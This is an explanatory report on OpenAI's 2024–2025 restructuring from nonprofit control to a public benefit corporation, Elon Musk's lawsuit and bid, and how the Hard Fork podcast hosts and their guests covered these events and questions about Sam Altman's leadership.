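# Hard Fork on OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and Elon Musk's lawsuit

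## OpenAI's changing structure and the podcast that covered it

*Hard Fork* is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026, and for most of those years they talked mainly about artificial intelligence. They returned repeatedly to the legal form of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI safely and for the benefit of humanity rather than for private gain. Ten years later it was a business worth about $500 billion, and it had just reorganized so that investors could hold ordinary shares. The hosts covered the restructuring, the state officials who could have contested it, and the efforts of Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, to stop it with a lawsuit and to take control of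 the company with a bid. The underlying question was whether the founding mission still bound anyone.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to pay profits to. Its formal mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to pay for research and products on a larger scale, it set up a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that limit, including any enormous profits from AGI, would go to the nonprofit.

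Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from critics who had campaigned against the change, describes what the nonprofit held under that arrangement. The nonprofit controlled the management of the business, and the mission came before profit. Its ordinary equity was small, about 2 percent according to reporting from 2023, but it had the right to all profits above the caps and the right to govern AGI itself. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, had a license to the company's technology that excluded AGI, so OpenAI could build AGI and decline to sell it.

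The nonprofit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he soon got the job back. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring effort to that episode.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests but do not have to put that purpose first. The PBC would run OpenAI's operations by itself, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science," a list that did not include AI safety.

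A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on April 9, 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On May 5, OpenAI reversed course and decided that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to remove the profit caps. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter dated May 15, the company defended the revised plan and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

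OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that several changes the company made after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general had improved it.

### Owning shares and choosing directors

A share in a company usually gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and a vote for the directors, so whoever owns most of the shares picks the board. OpenAI Group separates the claim from the vote, and a lot of confusion about who "owns" or "controls" OpenAI comes from treating them as the same thing.

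Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft held a 27 percent stake worth around $135 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists roughly the same share for Microsoft, 26 percent for the Foundation, and the remaining 47 percent for current and former employees and investors, all as of the closing. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. In January 2025, reports had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company depending on the valuation used.

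The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. When the deal closed, OpenAI had not disclosed the number of shares involved or the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders could not work out whether the nonprofit had received fair value for what it gave up. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer fast growth, even though the Foundation is supposed to slow the company down when safety requires it.

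The nonprofit Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, called Class N, rather than through its 26 percent economic stake. Class N stock carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a right to remove them. Even if the Foundation's economic stake became very small, it could still choose the board as long as it kept its Class N shares, and its own directors decide whether to give those up.

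One weak point in the arrangement is that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Microsoft, employees and other investors together held about 74 percent at closing, so if every share carries one vote, they could do this without the Foundation's agreement. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

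The overlap between the two boards is probably the bigger problem. Of the Foundation's eight directors at closing, seven also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, including Altman. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors is therefore mostly a power these people hold over themselves. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Altman's quick return after his removal in 2023 somewhat supports Weissman's view, although the removal itself looks like a counterexample.

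### What the attorneys general obtained

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, so the law lets the state sue instead. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." California's authority comes from a statute on charitable trusts that also covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets there.

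Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the conversion plan, and hired independent counsel and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, worked alongside her. Both agreed not to object to the structure in return for commitments, twenty by Not For Private Gain's count, but neither endorsed it as the best one available.

The safety terms go furthest. In a 2025 memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General, OpenAI accepted a rule, written into its certificate of incorporation, that its directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but on these questions OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.

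The Safety and Security Committee also stays with the nonprofit, and a contract effectively gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings as an observer but cannot be a board member.

How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a safety question. The California agreement includes every decision the committee makes in that role, but the committee's full powers come from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not made public. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. The attorneys general also did not restore the nonprofit's old right to govern AGI. Microsoft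 now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and Fortune reported that this includes AGI.

Most of the other commitments concern the board and outside supervision:

- The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and a majority of its directors must be independent of management.
- The company must follow the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. The promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so in Not For Private Gain's reading it does not legally bind the company.
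- Within a year of closing, a second Foundation director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.
- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
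- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its own right to appoint directors.

Notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. The California agreement expressly does not affect other litigation, so it settled nothing in Musk's suit.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Both judgments are defensible, because the nonprofit ended up with much less than it had in 2019 but much more than OpenAI first proposed to leave it. People who argue about the restructuring often compare it with different starting points. The date of a remark therefore matters, since a criticism from early 2025 may be aimed at a plan that OpenAI dropped that May.

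### The hosts and their interests

Roose and Newton pitched the show in 2021 with cryptocurrency in mind ("hard fork" is a crypto term). Roose, in *Leaving The Times*, recalls that ChatGPT came out within weeks of the first episode. Listeners came for the AI coverage, and the hosts soon focused on it almost entirely. By Roose's count, they interviewed Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, twice each. Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, writes that from the beginning he and Roose asked executives how they planned to build their systems safely.

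Roose had been a Times columnist since 2017, and Newton was Silicon Valley editor of The Verge before starting Platformer in 2020. Both disclosed on air that they had ties to companies in the story. StationLM's *Anthropic's Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), a transcript of the April 10 episode, records that Roose works for the Times, which is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity over alleged copyright violations, and that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

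Newton began making the disclosure in early 2025. Platformer's *Ethics policy* dates the partner's job, as a software engineer, to January of that year. On a Hard Fork episode in February 2026, just after the couple's engagement, Newton said the disclosure had been made for "the past year or so." Newton's 2024 comments about OpenAI therefore predate the partner's job. According to the policy, the partner found the job independently and will not act as a source, and the two share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate.

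The Times lawsuit gives Roose's employer a financial interest in beating OpenAI and Microsoft in court. The case is about copyright, not corporate structure, but the paper could still benefit if the public saw OpenAI as a company that breaks its word. Roose might favor his employer's side, or lean the other way to avoid looking partisan. Newton has a more personal interest, because part of his household's income comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investment. OpenAI wanted the restructuring partly to raise capital, so a failed restructuring could have helped Anthropic.

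Both interests run against OpenAI, so a favorable remark about the company on *Hard Fork* is less likely to reflect bias than a hostile one. But the show also has a reason to be favorable, because it needs AI executives to keep agreeing to interviews. The hosts also have a declared point of view. In *Introducing Machine Gods* (2026), Newton and Roose say that the people who warn about AI's dangers "have been right about a lot of things for a long time," but insist that journalism should leave room for what could go well.

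That essay introduced their new podcast, *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show about AI that Roose and Newton now make in partnership with NPR. Roose had announced in June 2026 that the two would leave to start their own company, and their last *Hard Fork* episode came out on September 18. The Times continued the show in October with a guest host, the technology writer Max Read.

### What survives of the coverage

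*Hard Fork* covered OpenAI's structure in the hosts' own discussions, in interviews, and in commentary on the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. The hosts, two informed reporters, discussed events within days, so their conversations are good evidence of how the story looked at the time but weaker evidence of what was happening inside the company. They interviewed people with direct knowledge, most of whom had something to gain or lose by their answers. The trial commentary is the easiest to check because readers can compare it with the court record.

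Some episodes are available in text only as descriptions or machine transcripts. Descriptions give the topics and guests but seldom what anyone argued. For example, the entry for the hosts' last episode in The New York Times' *Hard Fork* listing mentions an explanation of "why everyone is suddenly talking about A.I. safety" but does not include it. Machine transcripts preserve the argument but garble names. StationLM turns Casey Newton into "Casey Neude" and the New Yorker writer Andrew Marantz into "Andrew Moranj." It also runs the two hosts' lines together without speaker labels, so only a listener who already knows them can tell from their disclosures which one works for the Times and which is engaged to someone at Anthropic.

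## What the hosts said about the lawsuit, the bid and the restructuring, 2024–2025

The available text of the hosts' own discussions of OpenAI's structure in 2024 and 2025 is limited to short episode descriptions. Roose and Newton gave a lead segment to Musk's lawsuit in March 2024. The description of that episode lists the questions they discussed but not their answers, and it does not separate one host's view from the other's. The descriptions closest to the later events are less detailed, and none is about Musk's bid or the completed restructuring. They do not show what either host concluded about nonprofit control, the attorneys general or the safety mission, or whether either changed his mind. Lawyers and other reporters were working on the same questions in the same weeks, and their answers give some idea of whether the hosts were asking the right questions.

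### The lawsuit of March 2024

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, at the end of February 2024. Rai (2024) reported in *Elon Musk is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk accused them of breaching the startup's "founding agreement" and putting profit ahead of benefiting humanity. The word "agreement" mattered legally because a private person usually cannot enforce a charity's commitment to the public, but can sue over a broken agreement made with them.

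OpenAI answered on March 5 with a blog post complaining that Musk "sued us when we started making meaningful progress" (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit*). The post included emails going back to 2015. OpenAI also argued that its products already served the public, citing the free version of ChatGPT and projects to speed up Albania's entry into the European Union and preserve the Icelandic language. PC Gamer judged this argument the weakest part of the reply (*OpenAI fires back at Musk lawsuit*).

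In a timeline that December, OpenAI gave a fuller account of the history covered by the emails. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars of computing power to build AGI, and that summer they and Musk agreed that a for-profit was the next step. In the fall Musk demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the job of chief executive. He set up a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation, which is the legal form OpenAI adopted eight years later. OpenAI added in a later post, *The truth Elon left out*, that it had turned down his offer to merge it into Tesla, and that Musk then left, giving OpenAI a "0% chance of success" unless it raised billions.

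Although one litigant selected this material from its own files, it is hard to believe after reading it that Musk objected in principle to a for-profit OpenAI. The material has much less bearing on whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, because even if a donor is a hypocrite, a charity still has a duty to the public to pursue its purpose.

Roose and Newton discussed the case three days after the blog post, in the Hard Fork episode *Musk vs. OpenAI + Europe’s Tech Crackdown + A Month With the Vision Pro*. They covered the case's possible "impact on the company" and who would gain from it. The episode's further reading included a Times article on OpenAI's claim that Musk had tried to merge it with Tesla. The episode description contains nothing else on the subject.

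Other commentators doubted Musk's legal case. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expected Musk to lose because there was no contract to breach, though he thought the suit highlighted how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit origins. M.G. Siegler, another technology writer, quoted a legal expert named Quinn, who said that nonprofit law allows only a nonprofit's dues-paying members, its directors and state regulators to bring this kind of challenge, and that Musk was none of these. If Delaware had brought the same case, Quinn said, "I would say, 'Ooh they're in trouble.'"

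OpenAI was just as dismissive in court, calling the suit "incoherent" and "frivolous," Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*. Musk withdrew the case that June. The skeptics were right about that version of it, but in August he filed a new suit in federal court, which eventually went to trial.

Quinn's objection is the more useful of the two for understanding what came later. If Musk was the wrong plaintiff, the complaint could still be a good one coming from a state official, and Delaware's attorney general opened a review seven months after the episode. The hosts' question about "impact on the company" could cover this point, but the episode description does not mention the attorneys general.

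Musk was the obvious person to benefit from the suit, since he owned a rival AI company. Hetzner reported that OpenAI feared the suit was a ruse to get access to its proprietary technology. The Times, which published the show and employed Roose, had also sued OpenAI, in December 2023. CJR's *OpenAI and Microsoft respond to the Times* (2024) covered the two disputes together the day before the episode came out. The Times accused OpenAI of trying to "free-ride" on its journalism, a complaint with no direct connection to the nonprofit, but both plaintiffs portrayed OpenAI as having taken something meant for other purposes and made money from it.

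### The restructuring plan in autumn 2024

*Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024) reports that Altman told staff in September 2024 that the change would come the following year. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Hard Fork* reproduces the show's own descriptions of the episodes closest to that news. The September 27 episode mainly covered Meta's augmented-reality glasses and a Google note-taking tool, followed by a game in which the hosts draw headlines out of a hat. The October 4 episode opened with California's AI bills and closed with "OpenAI's massive fund-raising deal." Neither description mentions the restructuring. The hosts may well have discussed it anyway, since it was closely connected to the fund-raising, and the description of a 70-minute episode can easily omit what came up in passing.

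The most detailed public discussion of the plan that autumn was on another podcast, run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and interviews researchers at length. Its host Rob Wiblin interviewed Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA. They discussed a conflict of interest among OpenAI's staff and investors, who would own more of the company if the nonprofit accepted less. The people who knew most about what the nonprofit was giving up therefore had a financial reason to underprice it. The board's independent members would have to bargain against them from a weaker position. Chan Loui and Wiblin thought the interest of the California and Delaware attorneys general might give those directors the support they needed.

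They also considered whether any price could be enough. The episode's notes mention a payment of $80 billion in paper assets, which would make the nonprofit one of the richest foundations in the world. But Chan Loui argued that the nonprofit mattered less as a source of grants than for its position inside a company building AGI, where it could influence how the company did it. Once outside, it would be an ordinary corporate foundation with a lot of money and no say in how the company built AGI. On this view, the nonprofit's control could be priceless, meaning that no sum would let it pursue the founding mission as well from outside.

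One counterargument is that control matters only to the extent that directors are willing to use it, so a board that never overrules management might do more good with $80 billion. But a board that accepts this argument has to explain why it should be trusted to spend that money well when it could not be trusted to oversee management.

### Musk's bid and the price of control

On February 10, 2025, investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for what the first reports called the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A nonprofit has no shares and can't be bought, so Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* took the offer to be for the nonprofit's assets, meaning its control of the business and its right to all profits above the caps. The nonprofit would continue, with the money and, as 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* put it, "the freedom to stick with its current charitable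 mission."

Altman posted a reply offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, and Musk called him a "Swindler." *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman said unequivocally at a conference in Paris the next day that OpenAI was not for sale. The board rejected Musk's bid that week.

A rejected offer could still affect the restructuring, because the directors of a charity must get fair value when they part with its assets. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would give up control and its claim on profits above the cap in return for shares in the new company. The number of shares had to be negotiated, and there was no market price to refer to until Musk made his bid. If the directors now accepted much less than $97.4 billion from OpenAI's own side, an attorney general or a judge could ask why they had refused more for the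 same assets.

The floor was not firm, because the directors could answer that they doubted Musk's financing, or that a charity may turn down the highest bidder if that buyer would damage its mission. They could also say that control was not for sale at any price, but that was an awkward argument for a board planning to give it up. Investors also had reason to worry, because any increase in the nonprofit's share would shrink everyone else's.

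Reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, so Musk's $97.4 billion offer was more than three times as much. Those reports equated $30 billion with 9 to 19 percent of OpenAI, which implies that the whole company was worth between $160 billion and $330 billion. At those valuations, Musk's offer would have equaled roughly 30 to 60 percent of the company's worth.

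The nonprofit eventually got 26 percent of the company, a stake OpenAI values at about $130 billion. That is $32.6 billion, or about a third, more than Musk offered. The stake is worth more than the bid, despite being a smaller share of the company than the bid would have represented in February, because OpenAI's valuation rose to about $500 billion in the meantime.

At a $500 billion valuation, the 9 to 19 percent stake reported in January would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger percentage accounts for roughly the remaining $35 billion to $85 billion of the final stake. Musk's bid may have helped raise the percentage, but the attorneys general were also negotiating, and Delaware had its own financial adviser. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

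Musk offered $97.4 billion in cash, which would have kept its value if OpenAI had failed. The Foundation's stake is worth an estimated $130 billion, based on what investors paid for other shares. To spend any of it, the Foundation has to find buyers for its shares, and a very large sale could push the price down. But the shares could also rise, and the final deal let the Foundation keep the right to appoint the company's directors, which it would have lost under Musk's offer. The two sums are therefore prices for different things. The bid is most comparable to the December plan, because the nonprofit would have lost control under both.

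None of the available episode descriptions covers the bid, so Roose's and Newton's views of it are missing. Their 2024 question about who benefits also applies to the bid, though the answer is less obvious than it was for the lawsuit. Big Technology reported from Paris that Altman thought Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down" and called him a competitor. Chan Loui said in *Emergency pod* that most people saw the offer as "a game of chess" to bring the price up to around $100 billion, so that if OpenAI succeeded in converting, "it won't be on the cheap." Both could be true. Even if Musk wanted only to obstruct OpenAI, his bid would still have strengthened the charity's bargaining position, and judging it by his motives alone would miss that effect.

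Chan Loui also responded to doubts that Musk could pay, saying he might ask whether OpenAI could, since it was "madly raising money" to develop AGI and had mentioned only stock in the new for-profit as compensation for the nonprofit.

### The court order of March 2025

Musk had also asked the federal court to stop the conversion while his case was pending. On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, but offered an early trial on the central claims. She left open whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. Quinn had raised a version of this problem a year earlier, that Musk might have no right to sue even if his complaint was sound.

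Chan Loui described a way around this in a second *Emergency pod*, subtitled "Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI." If the judge thought an attorney general was staying out for political reasons, Chan Loui said, she could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public. OpenAI could therefore still face a challenge even though Musk lacked standing and even if the states did not intervene. Chan Loui raised this only as a possibility, and the court never had to do it, because both attorneys general were already reviewing the plan and went on to negotiate changes.

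The order makes the hosts' question about the lawsuit's impact harder to answer than it seemed in March 2024. Musk lost the motion, and the conversion could legally go ahead. But OpenAI now had to raise money and negotiate with two states while facing a trial that could upset any agreements it reached, so the lawsuit could change its plans even if Musk won nothing.

### The retreat in May and the outcome in October

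OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In Hard Fork's *Bad Apple + The Rise of the AI Empire + Italian Brain Rot* (2025), released four days later, the hosts discussed a court order against Apple and interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about her new book on OpenAI. The episode description mentions Hao's view that the benefits of using OpenAI's tools do not outweigh the moral costs, but it does not mention the announcement. Newton's Platformer column that June, *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, covers the hosts' live interview with Altman and does not analyze the new plan.

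Others argued about what OpenAI had conceded. Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?* pointed out that the company had not defined "control" precisely, though the article presumed it meant a majority of the voting rights. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told a Politico podcast that "this does not seem at all like a victory." Several experts worried that OpenAI had found a way to get what it wanted with less scrutiny.

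Chan Loui and Wiblin had similar doubts in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded the day after the announcement. They thought the change could turn out to be largely cosmetic, but they also saw a gain for the states. The December plan would have taken control of OpenAI away from the charity, leaving the states to supervise a grant-making foundation while the company did as it liked. Because the nonprofit kept control, the states still had a legal reason to involve themselves in how OpenAI develops AI. This seems the best argument that the retreat was real, and it holds even if the nonprofit's directors turn out to be timid.

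After the announcement, Jennings, in Delaware, said she would review the new plan to ensure that "the nonprofit entity retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity," according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Musk's lawyer said the lawsuit would continue.

The hosts' reaction to the completed restructuring that October is also missing. Obsolete, which obtained and published the new company's charter, called the result a win on governance relative to the earlier proposal but "an enormous loss on the profit caps" in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. All profit above the old caps would have gone to the nonprofit. Its 26 percent stake now gives it a claim on about a quarter of that profit, plus whatever the warrant brings. The difference is small if OpenAI becomes an ordinarily successful company, since the caps might never have applied.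 Obsolete estimates that it could run to trillions of dollars if OpenAI builds AGI and captures much of the value, which is the case the caps were designed for.

The governance win depends on enforcement. Not For Private Gain took some encouragement from Jennings, who reminded OpenAI that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" when the public interest required it.

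## What guests told the show about OpenAI's control and leadership

About seven weeks after OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, Roose and Newton interviewed Altman and Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, in front of 700 people in San Francisco. They never asked what "control" would mean. The restructuring comes up only twice in the machine transcript of the Hard Fork episode, both times in passing.

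### Altman and Lightcap on stage, June 2025

The restructuring first came up when one host listed OpenAI's recent news, including a $200 million defense contract, a toy deal with Mattel, a data-center project and "your attempted conversion to a for-profit company." The next question was about Mark Zuckerberg hiring away OpenAI's staff.

The second came in a question about Microsoft. A host said OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the conversion, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had considered reporting Microsoft to the government for anticompetitive behavior. Altman replied that he'd had "a super nice call" the day before with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He admitted to "points of tension" but said he expected the partnership to last a very long time. He did not say whether Microsoft would agree to the conversion or what it wanted in return.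 A host jokingly called this "a non-denial denial" and moved on to President Trump. Nobody mentioned the attorneys general, who were still reviewing the plan.

Musk came up only as the owner of a social network. A host called him "a man who is trying to destroy your company" and asked why Altman still posted there. Altman asked where else he should go. The hosts did not ask about the lawsuit or the bid.

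The hosts' safety questions covered products and regulation, but not who inside OpenAI could stop a release. Altman conceded that the company's o3 model made things up somewhat more often than its predecessor. He also said OpenAI had not worked out how to get a warning through to users on the edge of a psychotic break. He still wanted some regulation of "the really risky capabilities," but he opposed a patchwork of state laws and had lost some faith in policymakers' ability to keep up.

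Lightcap said that OpenAI's staff had debated whether the world would be different on the day they woke up with an incredibly powerful system, and had mostly agreed that it wouldn't. This bears on OpenAI's structure, though no one remarked on it. The 2019 arrangement gave the nonprofit special rights over AGI, which are hard to use if no one can say when AGI has arrived.

The hosts also asked Altman about an essay in which he had written that "the takeoff has started," and whether OpenAI was hiding a superintelligence in the basement. He said it wasn't. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a later objection from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that the essay arguably marked the point at which OpenAI's Charter called for it to stop competing and start cooperating. Altman could have answered that the promise applies only when a safety-conscious rival is ahead, but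 he would have had to say whether he still considered himself bound by it.

The hosts had planned to spend five or six minutes introducing OpenAI's situation, but Altman and Lightcap walked on early, and Altman pressed Roose about the Times lawsuit. He objected to the paper's position that OpenAI must preserve users' chat logs, even ones they had asked it to delete. The disruption probably doesn't explain the missing questions, because the hosts said in their recorded introduction that they had covered much of what they wanted to, including the business, job losses and mental health.

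The hosts had plenty of material for a harder interview about leadership. Fortune (2025) had reported days earlier on the doubts of two senior figures at the time of Altman's 2023 dismissal. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI," and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button." A year before that report, Helen Toner, another director at the time of the dismissal, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

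The hosts discussed Altman's dismissal only between themselves. One of them, apparently Newton, recalled that Altman's first appearance on the show came two days before the board fired him, and called the man they had just met "a person who is fully in control." This was a reasonable judgment of Altman's manner, given how he took the stage, but nothing he said that night supported it as a claim about OpenAI's governance. Altman emailed the hosts afterwards to apologize for his behavior.

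### What Farrow and Marantz found about the 2023 dismissal

Farrow and Marantz came on the show on April 10, 2026, four days after The New Yorker published their investigation of Altman. They had spoken to more than a hundred people. Marantz and Roose both said on air that they are old friends.

The board said in 2023 that Altman was not "consistently candid," and outsiders had been guessing since then what he had done. The guests said no single act explains the board's statement. Sutskever had compiled memos for the board, and Dario Amodei had kept his own notes before he left OpenAI to found Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters described these papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Marantz joked that the memos should have been a 16,000-word article in the first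 place, because the incidents only make sense together.

This also helps explain why the dismissal failed. The directors gave the public almost no detail, and some prominent investors sided with Altman because they had nothing else to go on. The guests said some of those investors now doubt they would have backed him if they had known more. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview with both reporters, Farrow agreed that the old board had handled the affair badly. Altman says he meant to accept the decision until others fought it. The reporters describe him setting up "a sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spending more than twelve hours a day on calls.

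The guests' most important finding about oversight was that the outside investigation that followed never produced a written report. The directors who left had insisted on the investigation as a condition of going, and a law firm carried it out. OpenAI then published about 800 words, which referred to a breakdown in trust and cleared the way for Altman to stay. For two years people asked where the full report was. The guests told *Hard Fork* they had learned that the findings were never put in writing from one of the two directors who oversaw the inquiry, both of whom Altman had helped to choose. That director maintained that a written report "was not needed."

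Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie." The dispute matters for nonprofit control because a board that can dismiss its chief executive needs to know why an earlier board did so, and later directors had no document to consult. One host called the missing report a favorite detail of the piece, but neither host asked what it meant for the Foundation's directors.

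### Documents, named witnesses and anonymous ones

The article reports a good deal about OpenAI's structure that never came up on the podcast, including a dispute over a board vote on creating the capped-profit company. Holden Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the deal badly undervalued the nonprofit, and notes from the time record him voting against it. After a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might invite investigation, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave the reporters the minutes, but these can't settle the question because their accuracy is in dispute. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, although the notes predate Anthropic.

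Amodei's papers include a complaint about the Charter. He had asked Altman to protect its promise to help a rival, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found a clause in the Microsoft deal that let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei says Altman denied that the clause existed, so he read it aloud and finally made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this. The clause is easier to check than the conversation, and it is more serious because it would have let an investor veto a safety commitment.

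The named witnesses mostly speak about safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool." Four unnamed people who worked on or closely with the team put the real figure at 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the alignment team still exists and has one of the largest computing budgets in OpenAI's research. Both accounts could be accurate, since they describe different years.

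Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, confirmed that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. In thezvi's excerpts, Altman gives no answer on this point.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, described an earlier plan to have world powers, including Russia and China, bid against each other for the company's technology. Executives dropped it after several employees talked of quitting. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas discussed, and Greg Brockman, the co-founder behind it, says he wasn't serious. Hedley thought Altman worried more about losing staff than about starting a war, which would mean that employees restrained the company more than its legal mission did.

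The harshest remarks, which a host read out on the show, came from people the reporters do not name. A board member called Altman "unconstrained by truth." A Microsoft executive saw a small but real chance that history would rank him with the fraudster Bernie Madoff. The quotations show how strongly some insiders feel, but listeners can't tell what the speakers stand to gain. The host asked whether they were former admirers or people with an old grudge. The guests said that some of their sources had been both Altman's friend and his enemy, and that changes of opinion are to be expected in an industry where Altman has, by his own estimate, invested in about 400 companies.

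Altman replied to the New Yorker article on his blog the day the episode came out, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "incendiary," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also wrote that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and that he had behaved badly in the conflict with the old board. He wrote that he was proud of refusing Musk unilateral control of OpenAI. After an editor at Transformer pointed out the post seemed to blame the article for the attack, Altman said he regretted some of the wording, The Spokesman-Review reported.

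Thezvi, who does not admire Altman, judged the article mostly fair but thought it sometimes made ordinary events look suspicious.

### Rivals' campaigns against Altman

The guests separated their evidence from what Altman's competitors were spreading. On *Hard Fork* they said that intermediaries for Musk were circulating "pretty unsubstantiated material," and a host agreed that Altman was the target of a real smear campaign. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he had seen dossiers from intermediaries, some of whom were paid by Musk, and had taken nearly a dozen calls from officials, investors and rivals repeating lurid claims about Altman's private life. He checked the claims for months and found no evidence for them. Musk declined an interview, though other intermediaries answered some of the points.

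Farrow thought the false stories obscured the better-supported criticism. They also give Altman's defenders a fair reason to ask where any accusation started. Amodei and Musk both run competing companies, and both had reasons to dislike Altman well before they ran them.

### One man's character or the company's structure

The hosts disagreed about how much the investigation had settled. One said that every reporter who looks into Altman "winds up coming back with essentially the same story." The other objected that plenty of discerning people admire him, mostly in private, and asked whether the reporters had met any supporters with no financial tie to him. The reporters said they had. The guests thought much of the disagreement arose because people applied different standards. In their view, telling different audiences different things is normal for the head of a large business, but Altman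 had recruited people to a nonprofit research lab that put safety first.

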